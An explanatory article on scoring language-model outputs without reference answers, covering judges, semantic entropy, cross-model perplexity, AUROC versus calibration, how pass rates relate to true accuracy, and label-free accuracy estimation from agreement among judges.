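# Scoring model outputs without reference answers: ranking and calibrated accuracy

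## What a score without a reference answer can and cannot say

Large language models produce far more text than people have time to check. When a task comes with an answer key, a program can check the answers by comparing them with the key, or by running the model's code against unit tests, and count how many are correct. Most everyday requests have no key. For example, nobody has written down the correct summary of yesterday's meeting, so measuring how well a model summarises meetings means either paying people to read the summaries or scoring them some other way.

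A reference-free score is a number that a program gives an output without comparing it with a known right answer. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reference-based scoring, which needs a human-written answer and so can't be used at run time. An organisation might use reference-free scores to decide which outputs to accept and which to escalate to a stronger model or a human reviewer. The share it accepts is its coverage. It might also use the scores to choose between two models, or to report a model's true accuracy, θ, which is the share of its outputs that are correct. Measuring θ directly takes a labelled sample, a set of outputs whose correctness people or another trusted check have established.

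Choosing the better model only requires scores that rank the models correctly, but reporting an accuracy requires scores close to the true accuracy. Scores can rank models correctly while being far from their true accuracies, or be close to those accuracies and still get the ranking wrong.

### The main kinds of score

A judge is a language model that grades another model's output, or its own. It receives a prompt containing the request, the response and instructions, and returns a verdict (correct or incorrect) or a grade on a scale. Some prompts instead show it two responses and ask which is better. A similar score, verbalized confidence, is the number a model writes, say 80%, when asked how sure it is of an answer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), this number sometimes matches the observed success rate better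 than the model's internal probabilities do, although it changes with the phrasing of the prompt.

Those internal probabilities can themselves serve as a score. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35, and the tenth root of that is 0.9. But the score depends on wording as well as meaning. A model that splits its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" looks unsure of the answer when it is unsure only about the phrasing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives this as the reason token probabilities can mislead on free-form text.

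Agreement among repeated samples gets around the wording problem. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute over meanings instead of word sequences. The procedure has a simple form in Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. Draw k answers to the same question with some randomness switched on. Put two answers in the same cluster if each one implies the other, according to a smaller model trained to detect implication. Then take the share of answers in each cluster, p(C), and compute

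H = −Σ p(C) · log p(C)

If ten samples fall into clusters of seven, two and one, H is 0.80, or 0.35 after division by its maximum, log 10. This normalized score is 0 when all ten samples share one meaning and 1 when all ten differ in meaning. High entropy is a warning sign, but low entropy is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it may seem, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also gets 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which are a subset of all errors.

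A second model can sometimes catch the confident mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the question and the first model's answer to a different model, and read off how improbable that second model finds each token of the answer. Their cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token))

with the probabilities taken from the second model, which generates nothing itself. In their illustration Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that token a low probability. Other versions of the idea have several models answer the question and check whether the answers agree in meaning, which costs more because every model has to write.

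Trained quality estimators are the oldest of these methods. In machine translation, researchers have long fitted regression models that predict a human rating from the source sentence and its translation. Reward models, which came from language model training, do much the same for whole solutions or single steps of reasoning. Hsu and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the quality score they cared about from easily obtained signals such as verbalized confidence and sample agreement, and as few as 16 labelled examples gave useful predictions. A reference-free method can therefore still need labels, since an estimator of this kind scores an output without a right answer but first has to be fitted on other outputs that have been graded.

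### Ranking quality and calibration

Ranking quality is how reliably better outputs, or better models, receive higher scores. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

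On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Gorbett and Jana's cross-model perplexity reached a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's own token probabilities. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published values for realistic factual questions and finds most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. An AUROC applies only to the target it was measured on. Pishehvar and colleagues got 0.871 from semantic entropy for spotting a small model's mistakes on a set of school arithmetic problems. Spotting the questions where the small model fails *and* a large one would succeed is a different task, because it has different positives and depends on the large model's behaviour, which the signal doesn't measure.

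Calibration is agreement between score and frequency: of outputs scored 0.8, about 80% are correct. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write the condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the score and Y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from it. Sort the outputs into groups with similar scores, take the distance between mean score and observed accuracy in each group, and average over the groups, weighting each by its size n out of N outputs:

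ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − mean score|

The grouping matters more than one would like. Suppose a group mixes equal numbers of outputs scored 0.6 and 0.8, and the 0.6s are right 80% of the time while the 0.8s are right 60% of the time. Mean score and accuracy are both 0.7, and the group contributes nothing to the ECE although every score in it is off by 0.2. Finer groups would expose that, but they contain fewer outputs each and their accuracies get noisy. Chatterjee and Barber give a precise version of the difficulty: without assumptions about how the data behave, no estimator of the true calibration error has a worst-case bias that vanishes as the sample grows. (They work with squared distances, but the problem is the same.)

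The Brier score is the mean of (score − Y)², computed without grouping outputs. Its expected value is lowest when each score equals the actual chance of being correct. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it decomposes into calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs) and an uncertainty term that depends only on the overall accuracy. The Brier score is therefore a decent overall measure, but it doesn't show whether a bad result comes from poor calibration or poor resolution.

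Ten answers are enough to show how these measures differ. Five are correct and five are wrong, so the true accuracy θ is 0.5. The signed gap is θ minus the mean score, and it is negative when the mean score is higher than the true accuracy. ECE here groups outputs with identical scores.

| Scores | AUROC | Mean score | Signed gap | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.99, wrong 0.90 | 1 | 0.945 | −0.445 | 0.455 | 0.405 |
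| All ten 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Correct 0.2, wrong 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Scores of 0.99 for the correct answers and 0.90 for the wrong ones rank the answers perfectly. All 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, and a reviewer who knew to set the threshold at 0.95 would catch every error. But someone who read the scores as probabilities would expect nine or ten correct answers and get five. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check.

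Both scorings also depend on knowing which answers are correct, and the scores don't supply that. The line at 0.95 is obvious only to someone who has seen which answers are wrong, and 0.5 is the right constant only because half the answers are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the related point that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the overall accuracy.

In the bottom row of the table, the mean score is exactly right but every individual score is badly wrong. Medical statisticians have long distinguished a correct average from calibrated individual scores, since a hospital may want to know both how many patients will fall ill and which ones. *Calibration*, a 2019 paper on clinical prediction models, sets out four levels of calibration and calls the least strict, a correct average, calibration-in-the-large. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical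 Utility of Risk Scores* explains that the levels are nested, so scores that meet a stricter level also meet the weaker ones. If outputs scored r are correct a fraction r of the time, for every r, then the mean score over all outputs equals the accuracy, but a correct mean does not imply that the individual scores are calibrated.

AUROC depends on the scores only through one comparison per pair, so applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. Squaring the scores in the top row gives 0.98 and 0.81. Raising them to the fiftieth power instead gives 0.61 and 0.005, with a mean of about 0.31, which turns a very optimistic score into a pessimistic one. AUROC is 1 in both cases. A function that isn't strictly increasing can change AUROC. For example, adding 0.1 to every score and capping the results at 1 would tie all ten answers and lower AUROC to 0.5. Some researchers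 choose AUROC because it ignores the size of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to evaluate verbalized confidence and sample agreement because both may rise with correctness while their numerical values mean little.

Measured scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found model confidence that separated right from wrong answers well across several model families but still had a high ECE. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) plots methods by calibration and AUROC and presents the two as a trade-off, without assuming that a method good at one is good at the other. A well-calibrated score can also rank answers poorly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, where cutting the error rate from 25%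 to 5% by dropping low-scoring answers also discards 52% of the valid ones.

It would help if developers reported both properties for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

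### Ranking outputs and ranking models

AUROC measures how well a score ranks outputs, but a team choosing between models needs to rank the models, usually by averaging verdicts over many outputs. Averaging can produce a useful ranking even when single verdicts are unreliable. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on mathematical reasoning and found that they often got more than 80% of single verdicts right. The paper considers this too unreliable for trusting any one verdict, yet the judges ranked models consistently by performance.

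This works as long as the judge's errors affect every model about equally. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) observes that popular remedies for weak judges, such as juries and score averaging, rest on the unstated assumption that errors cancel. When they don't, a judge can be very accurate on single outputs and still rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 78%. The judge makes no mistakes on the first, but on the second it passes five wrong answers in every hundred outputs because of their style. It is right on 97.5% of verdicts overall, yet it scores the first model at 80% and the second at 83%. Hsu and colleagues quote a similar warning from Gera and colleagues, who compared dozens of judges.

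*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. Five judge models re-judged 4,000 pairwise contests among nine systems. Each contest had one human vote. On single verdicts, every judge had low agreement with the human votes. The median Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22. Agreement with the human ranking of the nine systems varied widely by judge. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and falls as pairs swap places, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that two pairs are out of order, and 0.17 means that fifteen are.

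The low κ probably makes the judges look worse than they are. One user's vote is a noisy standard, and it records what that user preferred, not necessarily what was correct. But that noise affects all five judges, so it can't explain why two of them nearly reproduced the human ranking while another produced a ranking nearly unrelated to it.

### What a pass rate measures

Simple algebra relates a judge's individual verdicts to the score it reports for a model. The judge marks each output correct or incorrect, and the pass rate p is the share it marks correct. Two quantities describe its mistakes: sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct outputs it passes, and specificity, q0, is the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

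An output can pass in two ways. It is correct and the judge passes it, which happens for a share θ·q1 of all outputs, or it is wrong and the judge passes it anyway, which happens for a share (1−θ)(1−q0). Adding the two gives

p = θ·q1 + (1−θ)(1−q0)

This is the equation in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a rearranged form that is easier to read:

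p = (1−q0) + (q1+q0−1)·θ

The pass rate p is a linear function of the true accuracy θ. It starts at 1−q0, the pass rate of a model that gets everything wrong, and has slope q1+q0−1, which is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). A perfect judge has J = 1, so p = θ. Lee and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, a judge that passes everything. Its q1 is 1 and its q0 is 0, so J is 0 and every model has a pass rate of 100%.

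A judge with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.60 passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Model A has a true accuracy of 60%, so out of 1,000 answers it gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The judge passes 570 of the correct answers and 160 of the wrong ones, for a pass rate of 73%. Model B has a true accuracy of 50%, so the judge passes 475 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 67.5%.

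The scores rank A and B correctly, but they are too high, by 13 points for A and 17.5 for B, because the judge accepts more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.5 because J is 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a linear filter that multiplies any true difference between two models by J. A smaller gap is harder to tell from sampling noise, so with these numbers it takes about 2.8 times as many outputs to separate A from B with the same confidence as it would with true labels.

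J also determines how well the verdicts rank single outputs. With only two possible scores and ties counted as half, AUROC equals (q1+q0)/2, or (J+1)/2, which is 0.775 here. That is in the middle of the range that published confidence signals reach on factual questions, so the judge in the example is realistic and, if anything, fairly good. Fiedler measured J for two judges marking two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and got estimates from 0.09 to 0.67.

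The example applies the same q1 and q0 to both models, and those measurements also show that this assumption is too favorable. On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Each model then has its own line relating pass rate to accuracy, so a higher pass rate does not guarantee a higher accuracy.

How much one can conclude from such scores is disputed. The most modest view is that they are good enough for ranking, because a judge that makes errors at the same rates on every model shrinks the gaps between models but preserves their order. A bolder view is that one can estimate accuracy without labels, using the scores and the pattern of agreement among the models or judges behind them. Others hold that estimating accuracy requires a labelled sample, because one needs values for q1 and q0 to calculate θ from p.

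## The view that reference-free scores are good enough for ranking

Many decisions require only a ranking of outputs, not an estimate of how many are correct. For example, a program that samples five answers to a question has to return one of them, and a reviewer with time for fifty outputs should read the fifty most likely to be wrong. The argument for using reference-free scores in these cases is that many errors that would make an accuracy estimate useless still leave a usable ranking.

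*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) shows that a judge's grades can become more accurate without ranking outputs any better. It tested 17 ways of recalibrating the grades against human ratings, and 14 of them significantly reduced the judge's error. But the median rank correlation with the human ratings stayed at 0.494 (Spearman's ρ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Someone who needs only the ranking would have gained nothing from recalibrating, though a correlation of 0.494 is mediocre.

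A judge can also rank outputs correctly but misjudge how much they differ. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater graded 20 pairs of program listings. Each pair held the raw output of a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into source code, and a version that a language model had cleaned up. Their grades had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both raters preferred the cleaned-up version in at least 18 pairs, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's grades as in the human's. With only one human rater, it is unclear which one misjudged the gap.

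### Two grades

A pass-or-fail judge with the same q1 and q0 on every model keeps the models in order, as the pass-rate formula showed. *LLMs Judging LLMs* calls such equal error rates "strong constancy" and proves that one judge is then enough to recover the ranking, even if nobody knows q1 or q0. This holds as long as the judge doesn't pass wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Pass rates alone don't reveal the models' true accuracies, however many outputs the judge grades. Models A and B from the earlier example had pass rates of 73% and 67.5%, and true accuracies of 60% and 50%. A perfect judge would produce the same pass rates if the accuracies were 73% and 67.5%. A judge that passes every correct answer and half the wrong ones would also produce them if the accuracies were 46% and 35%. A is more accurate in all three cases, but this ranking depends on the condition about reversed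 labels. A judge that passes 60% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones would give the same pass rates if B were the more accurate model, with 62.5% accuracy to A's 35%.

Judges may favour their own answers, so the paper proves a second version that allows a judge to treat its own answers differently from other models' answers. This version needs at least two judges and four models. Suppose X and Y are both judges and contestants, and C and D are only contestants. X passes 60% of C's answers, 70% of D's and 75% of Y's. Dividing one difference by another cancels X's error rates, so Y is 15/10 = 1.5 times as far above C as D is. Y is stricter and passes 40% of C's answers, 60% of D's and 50% of X's, which puts X halfway between C and D. This gives the order C, X, D, Y from worst to best without using either judge's verdicts on itself.

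### Three or more grades

With three grades, such as wrong, partly right and right, the ranking guarantee no longer holds. The proof is geometric. Under pass-or-fail grading, each model's pass rate is a point on a line between the judge's pass rate for wrong answers and its pass rate for correct ones. The more correct answers a model has, the closer it is to the second rate. Changing the judge's two rates changes how accurate each model looks, but it can't change which model is closest to the judge's pass rate for correct answers.

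With three grades, the shares of a model's outputs that the judge assigns to each grade sum to 1. Two shares therefore determine the third, and each model can be plotted as a point on a flat surface. The points lie inside a triangle (in general, a simplex) with one corner for each true grade. Each corner marks the shares the judge would assign to a model whose outputs all had that true grade, and a model's position in the triangle depends on its true mix of grades. Without labels, we can see the points but not the triangle. Any triangle that encloses the points and satisfies the assumptions could be the judge's, and two such triangles can imply opposite rankings of the same models.

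The table below gives a small example in which a judge grades 100 outputs from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3. The judge is either always right, or right except that it gives a 1 to one in five answers that deserve a 2. In both cases, it treats the two models alike.

| Model | Judge's grades (number of 1s, 2s, 3s) | Mean true grade if the judge is always right | True grades if it marks down one in five 2s | Mean true grade in that case |
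|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 | 5, 75, 20 | 2.15 |
| Q | 40, 16, 44 | 2.04 | 36, 20, 44 | 2.08 |

Q is better if the judge is always right, but P is better if the judge grades middling answers too harshly, because P has far more of them. Grading a million outputs would only measure the judge's grades more precisely, and adding judges does not remove the problem either.

The theorem applies only to some pairs of models. If one model gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, nearly any plausible triangle ranks them in the same order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* takes the result as support for the practitioners' advice to ask judges for pass or fail. I would caution, based on the same geometry, that pass-or-fail grading groups near misses with nonsense. If the judge passes near misses more readily than nonsense, its specificity will be lower on whichever model produces more of them, and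 its error rates will no longer be equal across the models.

### Allowing for doubt about the judge

Whether a ranking can be trusted therefore depends on the dataset, and the paper offers a Bayesian method for checking. The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over how the judge might behave, and updates it on the grades. One setting controls how much the judge's treatment may vary between models, and another controls how well the judge tells grades apart. The user first assumes the judge treats all models equally, then relaxes that assumption in steps and checks whether the ranking changes.

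In the experiments, the rankings often changed little. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MTBench conversations and SummEval news summaries, their correlation with the equal-treatment ranking stayed above 0.95 even at the loosest setting. It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. The Omni-MATH models had similar grades and so sat close together in the triangle, where a small shift in the posts can reorder them.

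The method hardly improves the ranking. On GPQA its ranking had a correlation of 0.916 with the true one, compared with 0.922 for a plain average of the judges' scores. It does improve the error bars. Its 95% intervals contained the true rank for 89% of the GPQA models, compared with 56% for intervals that allow only for sampling noise. On Omni-MATH the figures were 74% and 37%, so even the better intervals were too narrow there. The choice of prior also matters. One alternative prior didn't rule out reversed labels, and on MMLU-Pro it led to a reversed judge and a ranking with a correlation of −0.89 with the true one.

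One comparison in the paper's appendix favours the ranking view more than anything in its main results. A method that corrected the judges' scores using labels for 5% of the GPQA questions reached a correlation of only 0.77, well below the 0.92 from averaging with no labels at all. A small labelled sample removes bias but adds noise, and the noise can do more harm to an order. (The labels did pay off in the intervals, which contained the true rank for 89% of models.)

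### Swapping the model that computes the score

Ranking several answers to one question is a more favourable case, because the answers come from the same model and face the same scorer. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, tested whether the choice of scorer matters. Their method, ReFeri, picks one of five candidate answers with the help of a few worked examples. A second model, the estimator, reads the examples, the question and a candidate, and computes the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens. From this ReFeri subtracts a penalty:

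score = log P(candidate | question, examples) − [log P(example's answer | its question, candidate, other examples) − log P(example's answer | its question)]

The bracket measures how much the candidate and the other examples together help the estimator reproduce the answer to the most similar worked example. A large value suggests that the candidate copies that example instead of addressing the question. The score is still reference-free because only the worked examples come with correct answers.

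For the swap test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 11,020 candidates for 2,204 questions from six benchmarks, and three estimators scored the same candidates.

| Estimator | Perplexity | Correlation of perplexity with correctness | Accuracy of the selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.19 | −0.411 | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.25 | −0.395 | 52.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.20 | −0.396 | 53.5% |

Picking at random gives 43.7% accuracy. The likelihoods depend on the estimator, and the Qwen model assigns the text much lower likelihoods than Llama-3.1-8B does. But the correlation with correctness stays near −0.40, and selection accuracy changes by only about one point. Lee and colleagues explain that an estimator's peculiarities affect all the candidates for a question about equally, so they largely cancel when the candidates are compared.

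The selection accuracies are the better evidence. A correlation over all candidates probably comes partly from hard questions, where every candidate is both improbable and wrong, and that doesn't help anyone choose among the five. Some of the stable signals are also weak. ReFeri gains about ten points over chance, while a perfect selector would reach 71.6% on these candidates (an average worked out from the paper's task results), so ReFeri achieves roughly a third of the possible improvement. Majority voting, which needs no estimator, averages 50.9% on the same six tasks, though ReFeri also works on tasks such as code generation, where answers can't easily be counted as votes. Still, nearly half the answers ReFeri selects are wrong, and the ranking doesn't show this.

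### Ranking models in threes

A team that doesn't know which model to trust as a judge can have the models judge one another. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) presents a method inspired by the idea that an expert and a fairly knowledgeable person can both spot a novice. The method takes three models at a time, and each model judges the other two by whose responses are closer to its own. If two of the models both place the third last, the method treats the third as the worst.

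The faster of the two algorithms drops the worst of three models, adds the next one, and repeats until only two remain. It ranks those two at the top and starts again with the rest. The fuller algorithm compares every possible triplet and gives more weight to the judgments of models that win more comparisons, updating the weights until they converge. For n models, the computation grows as n² for the faster algorithm and n³ for the fuller one.

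Call the three accuracies a_i > a_j > a_k, and let m be the largest share of prompts on which two models give the same wrong response. The other two models are certain to place the weakest last if

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1 − m

Two models with accuracies of 90% and 80% must both be right on at least 70% of prompts, so they match each other at least that often. A third model with an accuracy of 60% can match either of them on at most 60% of prompts plus m, the share on which the pair gives the same wrong answer. If m is below 10 points, ranking models by how often they match either of the first two will put the third last. The method can also succeed when m is larger.

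On news summaries from a pool of 40 models, the fuller algorithm scored 0.889 for agreement with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect. A method that treated the most common word pairs across all the summaries as the right answer scored 0.805. But the "true" ranking came from word overlap with a reference summary, and the algorithm also compared responses by word overlap. The test therefore shows that the models can stand in for the reference summaries, but not that the top models write the best summaries.

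The method does badly when there are only a few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, two weak models that both wrongly answer "no" will each judge the other to be good. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that also compares the models' explanations and evidence, and reports better results than triplets or majority voting. The framework builds a consensus answer from the models it rates as most reliable, so it could still go wrong if those models share a mistake.

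### When the judge does not err alike

Ranking several models with one judge depends mostly on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for each model. Suppose model B is less accurate than model A but more persuasive, and the judge's specificity on B's answers is 0.40 instead of 0.60. Out of 1,000 answers from B, the judge still passes 475 of the 500 correct ones, but passes 300 of the 500 wrong ones instead of 200. B's pass rate rises from 67.5% to 77.5%, while A's stays at 73%, so B now ranks above A.

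A much smaller difference would do. If the judge has the same sensitivity on both models, and its specificity is lower by δ on B, then A stays ahead only while

δ < J · (θ_A − θ_B) / (1 − θ_B)

where J is the judge's value on A's answers. With these numbers the limit is 0.55 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.11, so a specificity of 0.49 on B's answers already produces a tie. If A's accuracy were 70%, the limit would be 0.22 and A would keep a narrow lead, 78.5% to 77.5%. Models that are far apart can tolerate quite unequal judging. This fits a result by Brocai and Becker that Han and Kim cite: in text ranking, disagreement was concentrated on pairs with small differences in quality, which limited its effect on the ranking.

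Unequal judging errors don't harm the ranking when they favour the better model. *LLMs Judging LLMs* derives the exact condition under which a pass-or-fail ranking is safe whatever the models' accuracies are. Apart from ties, the judge must pass the better model's correct answers at a higher rate than the worse model's correct answers, and its wrong answers at a higher rate than the worse model's wrong answers. The judge must also pass the better model's correct answers at a higher rate than the worse model's wrong ones. A weak model that is persuasive when wrong violates the requirement comparing the two models' wrong answers.

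Measured errors in reference-free scores often favour the weaker model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models using another model's answers as the key. This tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider, and understate that of stronger ones. Such a judge marks a stronger model's correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong, and accepts a weaker model's wrong answer when both made the same mistake. A judge that reads the reasoning might do better, but it can have other biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 before mitigation and warns that this could penalise models trained on text with less formatting.

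*LLMs Judging LLMs* simulated strong favouritism by changing 80% of the "incorrect" GPQA verdicts on models from the judge's own family to "correct". The correlation between the plain average of scores and the true ranking fell to 0.68, from 0.92 in the main experiment.

### What would show that a judge errs alike

The direct way to check whether a judge's error rates match across models is to label a sample of each model's outputs, large enough to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each. Fiedler recommends measuring J across the relevant judges and models before assuming that they share error rates. A large difference in J, such as the 0.18 and 0.53 measured on biology questions, is a clear warning that they don't. But equal values of J don't guarantee a correct ranking, because sensitivity and specificity must each match. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity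 of 0.80 on A's answers, J is 0.55, the same as for B in the original example. A's pass rate is then 53%, and B leads with 67.5%.

Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence, because judges can share a bias. Han and Kim found that the judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same contests, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

It also helps to know why the rates differ. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of clinical actions, and its judges at first seemed to favour records from their own model family. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. Planting the same faults in every model's outputs is therefore an easy way to test for favouritism, because those outputs are known to be wrong. But a difference in the rates distorts the ranking whatever its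 cause. If B's natural mistakes are mostly of a kind that the judge misses, B's pass rate will be too high even if the judge favours no model, so the test also has to include the mistakes that the models actually make.

Checking this assumption can take a lot of labels. In the running example, the judge still ranks the models correctly if its specificity differs between them by up to 0.11. Measuring that difference to within 0.11, with 95% confidence, takes about 156 wrong answers from each model, which means labelling roughly 390 of A's outputs and 310 of B's. Those 700 labels would also measure the accuracy gap directly, to within about 7 points. Since the true gap is 10 points, they would probably show that A is better without the judge. Checking the assumption saves work only if the measured error rates carry over to later comparisons, and a new version of either model could change them.

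## The view that accuracy can be estimated with no labels at all

Checking that a judge errs equally often on two models took about 700 labels in the last example. But labels may be unnecessary if several judges grade the same outputs and make their mistakes independently. We can then estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, and use their error rates to calculate the true accuracy of the outputs.

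### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose two graders mark yes-or-no items, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. A yes-or-no item has only one wrong answer, so they agree in both cases, on 58% of items in total. For two graders with the same accuracy a,

agreement = a² + (1−a)²

Someone who knows only the 58% agreement rate can solve this equation for a and get 70%. The equation also has a second solution, 30%, because two graders who are each right 30% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 70% of the time. Choosing 70% therefore requires assuming that the graders do better than chance.

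Graders with different accuracies need a third grader. For graders i and j,

2 · agreement − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

Three graders form three pairs, which gives three equations, enough to solve for their three unknown accuracies without labels. Suppose the first and second graders agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve the first grader and dividing by the third value gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, is twice the first grader's accuracy minus 1, so that accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for the second grader and 70% for the third.

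This version assumes that a grader is as good at recognising correct outputs as wrong ones, which is rarely true of a judge. If three judges each have their own sensitivity and specificity, there are seven unknowns, including the true accuracy θ. Their pass-or-fail verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must sum to 1, so seven frequencies are free to vary, which is just enough for seven unknowns. Two judges give only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

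### Latent class estimation

A latent class is a category that nobody observes directly, such as whether an output is correct. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when the true facts about the patient are unknown. Applied to judges, the method starts from a guess about which outputs are correct, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

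1. Treat the current guess as true, and compute θ and each judge's sensitivity and specificity from it.
2. Use those numbers to compute the probability that each output is correct, which becomes the new guess.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the current estimates are θ = 0.5 and, for each of three judges, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. Two judges pass an output and the third fails it. The weight for a correct output is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405, and the weight for a wrong one is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. The output therefore has a 0.0405 / 0.0885, or 46%, probability of being correct. It is more likely wrong than correct, even though most judges passed it, because these judges often pass wrong answers and seldom fail correct ones. The next round counts it as 0.46 of a correct output and 0.54 of a wrong one.

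Multiplying the three judges' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once we know whether the output is correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes this assumption when it fits the model to judges' verdicts, and uses the majority vote to decide which of the two classes to call correct. With only two judges, the method needs information beyond their verdicts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models classifying code comments, and took the starting values from 400 human annotations.

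Free-form answers rarely match exactly, so Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, used distance instead of agreement. They turned each model's answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and assumed that the unknown ideal answer had a vector too. If the models deviate from the ideal independently, the expected squared distance between two models is the sum of their squared distances from the ideal. Three models again give three equations. Writing e for a model's squared distance from the ideal and δ for the squared distance between two models,

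e_A = ½(δ_AB + δ_AC − δ_BC)

With δ_AB = 5, δ_AC = 8 and δ_BC = 9, the models' distances from the ideal are 2, 3 and 6, so A is best.

Guha and colleagues tested this on seven tasks with two pools of models. The method picked the best model in 9 of the 14 cases, compared with about three expected from random picks, and its quality scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with measured quality. This supports the view that label-free scores can rank models, but the scores measure distance from an ideal answer, not the percentage of correct answers. The ranking also depends on the models making independent errors. If B and C share a mistake that pulls their answers together, reducing δ_BC from 9 to 5, the same formula gives distances of 4, 1 and 4 for A, B and C, and B appears to be the best model.

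### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose the two graders are still each 70% accurate, but are wrong together on 17% of items instead of 9%. Each is wrong alone on 13%, so both are right on the remaining 57%, and they agree on 57% + 17% = 74%. Solving a² + (1−a)² = 0.74 gives an accuracy of about 85%, which is 15 points too high. The extra agreement comes entirely from their mistakes overlapping more often. Adding more graders wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. If every pair in a group of ten agreed on 74% of items, the three-grader equations would also give 85% for all of them.

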